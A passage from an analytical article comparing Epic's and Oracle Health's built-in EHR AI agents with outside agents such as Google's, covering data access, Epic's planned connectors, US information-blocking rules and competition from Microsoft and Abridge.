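Epic has 43.7% of the US market for hospital EHRs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic says more than 325 million patients have a record in its software. An outside agent at an Epic hospital depends on Epic to get the data, to change it, and to appear on the screen where clinicians work.

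Epic announced its three agents in August 2025, several months before the first of the four launches. Art summarises charts and drafts notes for clinicians. Emmie helps patients schedule and prepare for visits and explains their laboratory results. Penny works on billing, including codes and appeals. More than 300 health organisations use Art's summaries. In an Epic survey, 68% of users said that summaries with notes from other organisations showed them information they would not otherwise have found. The survey measured users' impressions, not how often summaries missed something, but it suggests that Google's offer to combine records from several hospitals is less unusual than the launch material implies.

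Epic is also connecting the agents to each other. In a visit format called Ergo Visit, Emmie questions the patient beforehand, and the two agents prepare a list of topics for the doctor. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reported in August that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to use it and that five physicians elsewhere were trying it.

Hospitals can build more agents with Epic's Agent Factory, which MedCity News (2026) described as a drag-and-drop platform. ECU Health used it to build an agent that summarises requests to transfer patients, which Epic estimates saves 20 hours a week. Early adopters have the platform now, but Epic doesn't plan to make it widely available until 2027. Epic also reports that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, though that could include hospitals that have switched on only one of the 120 features.

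Oracle Health has a similar product, the Clinical AI Agent. It listens to a visit, drafts the note and suggests next steps for the doctor to approve in Oracle's own EHR. AtlantiCare, a health system in New Jersey, reported that the agent cut documentation time by 41%, or 66 minutes a day, which implies that its doctors previously spent about two hours and 40 minutes a day on notes. The reduction is more than four times the one in the academic centre's randomised trial, so other hospitals cannot assume they would save as much. Oracle is also a Google partner and has sold Gemini models through its own cloud since 2025.

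### Agents outside the record and agents inside it

Google's agent runs outside the health record and reads it through a connector, while Epic's agents are built into the record and are only beginning to work outside it.

| | Google's agent | Epic's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where a clinician uses it | Google's app and connected services | The chart |
| Which records it reads | Epic and Oracle Health | Epic, plus records that other organisations share with the hospital |
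| How it reaches other systems | Google's connectors and partner agents | Connectors that outside developers build for Epic |
| What it can do to the chart | Nothing in the preview | Prepare notes for a clinician to review |
| If the hospital leaves Epic | The agent stays but loses its Epic link | The agents go too |

For the man with abdominal pain, either kind of agent might find the nurse's note about hives, as long as his two hospitals share records. Google's agent could then check his insurer's policy on CT scans and a specialist society's guidelines. Art would have the advantage in the next step because the specialist would already have the chart open and could correct the allergy list there.

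OpenAI can narrow that gap in some hospitals by placing ChatGPT within the EHR's layout, so that doctors can use it without leaving the chart. This still depends on what the EHR software allows.

On October 21, Epic announced Connectors, which let its agents look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. Developers can link their software to Epic's Art, Emmie and Penny, as well as to agents that hospitals build themselves (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). With a suitable connector, Penny could check a claim's status in a billing company's system, so a clerk would not have to.

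Most of this will take time to reach hospitals. Deans (2026) reported in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's app store from March 2027. Antonia Papajani, who manages Epic's relations with outside companies, said at the HLTH conference in November that Epic would also build incoming connections through MCP, so that other companies' agents could work with its software. Papajani did not give a month for the release or say which functions Epic would open.

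The MCP server that Epic released on October 30 lets AI software search Epic's technical documentation. This helps programmers but doesn't give an agent access to patients' charts.

Brendan Keeler, who leads interoperability work at the consultancy HTD Health, argued at the same event that "MCP is just an API". If Epic's software has no function for correcting an allergy from outside, sending the request through MCP will not create one. Keeler said that software that clicks and types on the screen as an employee would can sometimes do more of a job than the official interface permits. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, replied that direct connections are faster and cheaper to run. A hospital would prefer the direct connection for any task it covers, and may need the slower method for the rest.

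Technology leaders at three Epic customers, HealthPartners, Penn Medicine and Seattle Children's, said third-party tools still beat Epic's for certain jobs (Bruce, 2026, *What Epic still can't replace*).

### Rules against blocking access

Howard told the HLTH audience that Epic supplies the technology while patients and health systems decide which applications connect, adding, "We can't be the gatekeepers of every application." Epic's figures partly support this claim. The company counts 3,478 live applications that use its public interfaces. It also counts 10 billion patient records exchanged a year, 55% of them with organisations that don't use Epic.

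Those totals show that a lot of data moves, but not how much each application can do. Outside developers and hospital customers had complained to the news site STAT that it was difficult to get access or help. Papajani answered that developers can use the public interfaces without Epic's approval, and that anonymous complaints are hard to address without details. Even if a hospital has the final say over which agent connects, Epic, which sells agents of its own, still decides which functions to build for it and when.

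US law limits how far a record vendor can use that position. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits information blocking, which broadly means unreasonable interference with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban covers providers, developers of certified health software such as Epic and Oracle Health, and the networks that exchange records. A developer or network can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a provider can lose some of its Medicare payments.

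Suppose the clinic asks Epic to let Google's agent read the man's allergy list. Epic could not lawfully refuse just because it would rather sell Art, but it could refuse for a reason that fits one of the law's exceptions, such as a real security risk. The case is harder if the agent needs a function that Epic has never built. Certified software must offer standard interfaces for reading a defined set of data, but it doesn't have to offer them for every change an agent might make.

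A 2024 revision to the rules also created an exception for requests from outside companies to modify data. The exception does not apply when a provider makes the request to its own business associate, which for most hospitals includes the EHR vendor. A hospital that wants an agent to write to its charts would therefore do better to ask Epic directly than to have Google ask. In December 2025, the federal health department proposed removing this exception and stating explicitly that access by autonomous AI systems counts as access under the rules.

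Price could become another obstacle. On Stanford's specialist tasks, GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per attempt. A health system that ran 2,000 tasks of that size a day would send its EHR around 84,000 requests. The rules let a vendor recover its costs and make a reasonable profit, but they don't let it charge a customer more for using an agent that competes with its own. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether a vendor's prices follow these rules because they don't know its costs.

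A court case shows how the law can apply to software that works through the screen. PointClickCare, which sells EHRs to nursing homes, used practically unsolvable image puzzles to stop bots from collecting records. The bots belonged to Real Time Medical Systems, an analytics company that had the nursing homes' permission. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order barring the practice while the lawsuit continued, partly because Real Time was likely to show that it was information blocking. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a different vendor, but it increases the risk for any EHR company that shuts out a customer's agent without a well-documented reason.

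The law can require Epic to share a chart with Google's agent, but it generally doesn't apply to an AI company that isn't a certified developer or an exchange network. Google would therefore not usually have to give Epic the skills or stored context that a hospital had built up on Google's platform. The law doesn't cover most insurers either, so it gives an agent no general right to obtain a private plan's coverage policy.

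### Microsoft and Abridge

Comparing only Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI leaves out two important competitors. One is Microsoft, which announced Dragon Copilot, its assistant for clinicians, in March 2025, ten months before OpenAI's launch. Dragon Copilot combines medical dictation with the ambient documentation that Microsoft previously sold as DAX Copilot, one of the tools in the randomised trials. Microsoft has perhaps the longest record in this work of any big technology company, and an account that starts in January 2026 omits it.

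Microsoft also earns money in several ways. It sells its own assistant, offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud, and worked with Epic on the note-taking tool that is now part of Art. HealthLeaders called the collaboration rare for Epic and wrote that Epic aimed to persuade hospitals to end their contracts with other note-taking companies. Microsoft was therefore helping Epic compete with one of Microsoft's own products.

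Abridge is one of the companies with the most to lose from Epic's move. It specialises in drafting notes from recorded visits, and Kaiser Permanente chose it in 2024 for 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Before releasing its own tool, Epic had promoted Abridge as a close partner and built Abridge's software into clinicians' workflow. The release made Epic a competitor that also controlled the software in which Abridge's product appeared.

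Abridge is also moving towards the work that Google wants. In 2025, it and Highmark Health agreed to develop a tool that would start prior authorization during the visit. If the doctor seeing the woman with back pain mentioned the weakness in her foot, the software could detect before she left the room that this symptom met the insurer's rule. Highmark is now testing Google's agent as well.

Leaving out these two companies does little harm to a comparison of how the four products connect and how much they do on their own, but it would mislead a hospital that wanted to know who is ahead. For visit notes, Microsoft, Abridge and Epic matter more than Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, none of which launched a packaged tool for drafting them. Leaving out the record vendors is even more serious, because they compete across nearly all of the tasks.

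### Who is likely to keep the work

The case for the general AI companies rests partly on Kurian's argument that work crossing organisations needs a separate layer to coordinate it, since no record vendor runs all the systems involved. The Optum deal also shows that a company with great influence over claims will buy from a general AI developer. Record vendors need strong language models too. Epic's early generative features used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so a model maker can be paid even when the hospital buys from Epic.

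The record vendors have the better case for work that ends with an entry in the patient's chart. Their agents need no separate app, and clinicians can approve changes in the record itself. The vendors have also had years to sign contracts, pass security reviews and train hospital staff. An outside agent has to be good enough to justify repeating that effort, and a vendor can make this harder by adding a similar feature to software the hospital already pays for.

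Epic also has data that the general AI companies lack. It is building a prediction model called Curiosity from Cosmos, a research database with 23 billion medical encounters. Fierce Healthcare reported that Yale researchers tested Curiosity on 3,000 patients who had left an emergency department after treatment for abdominal pain. It predicted hospital admissions after a return visit better than a conventional machine learning model. The result shows that the data is useful, but the researchers did not compare Curiosity with Claude, GPT or Gemini.

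Record vendors may well do more of the work inside the chart, and outside agents more of it between organisations. Prior authorization falls between the two, because Epic's software already handles the first step with some payers.

Epic's incoming connections will test this in 2027. Google will lose its biggest disadvantage against Art if they let its agent prepare the allergy correction for the specialist to sign. If the agent can only read the chart, the specialist will still have to type in the correction.
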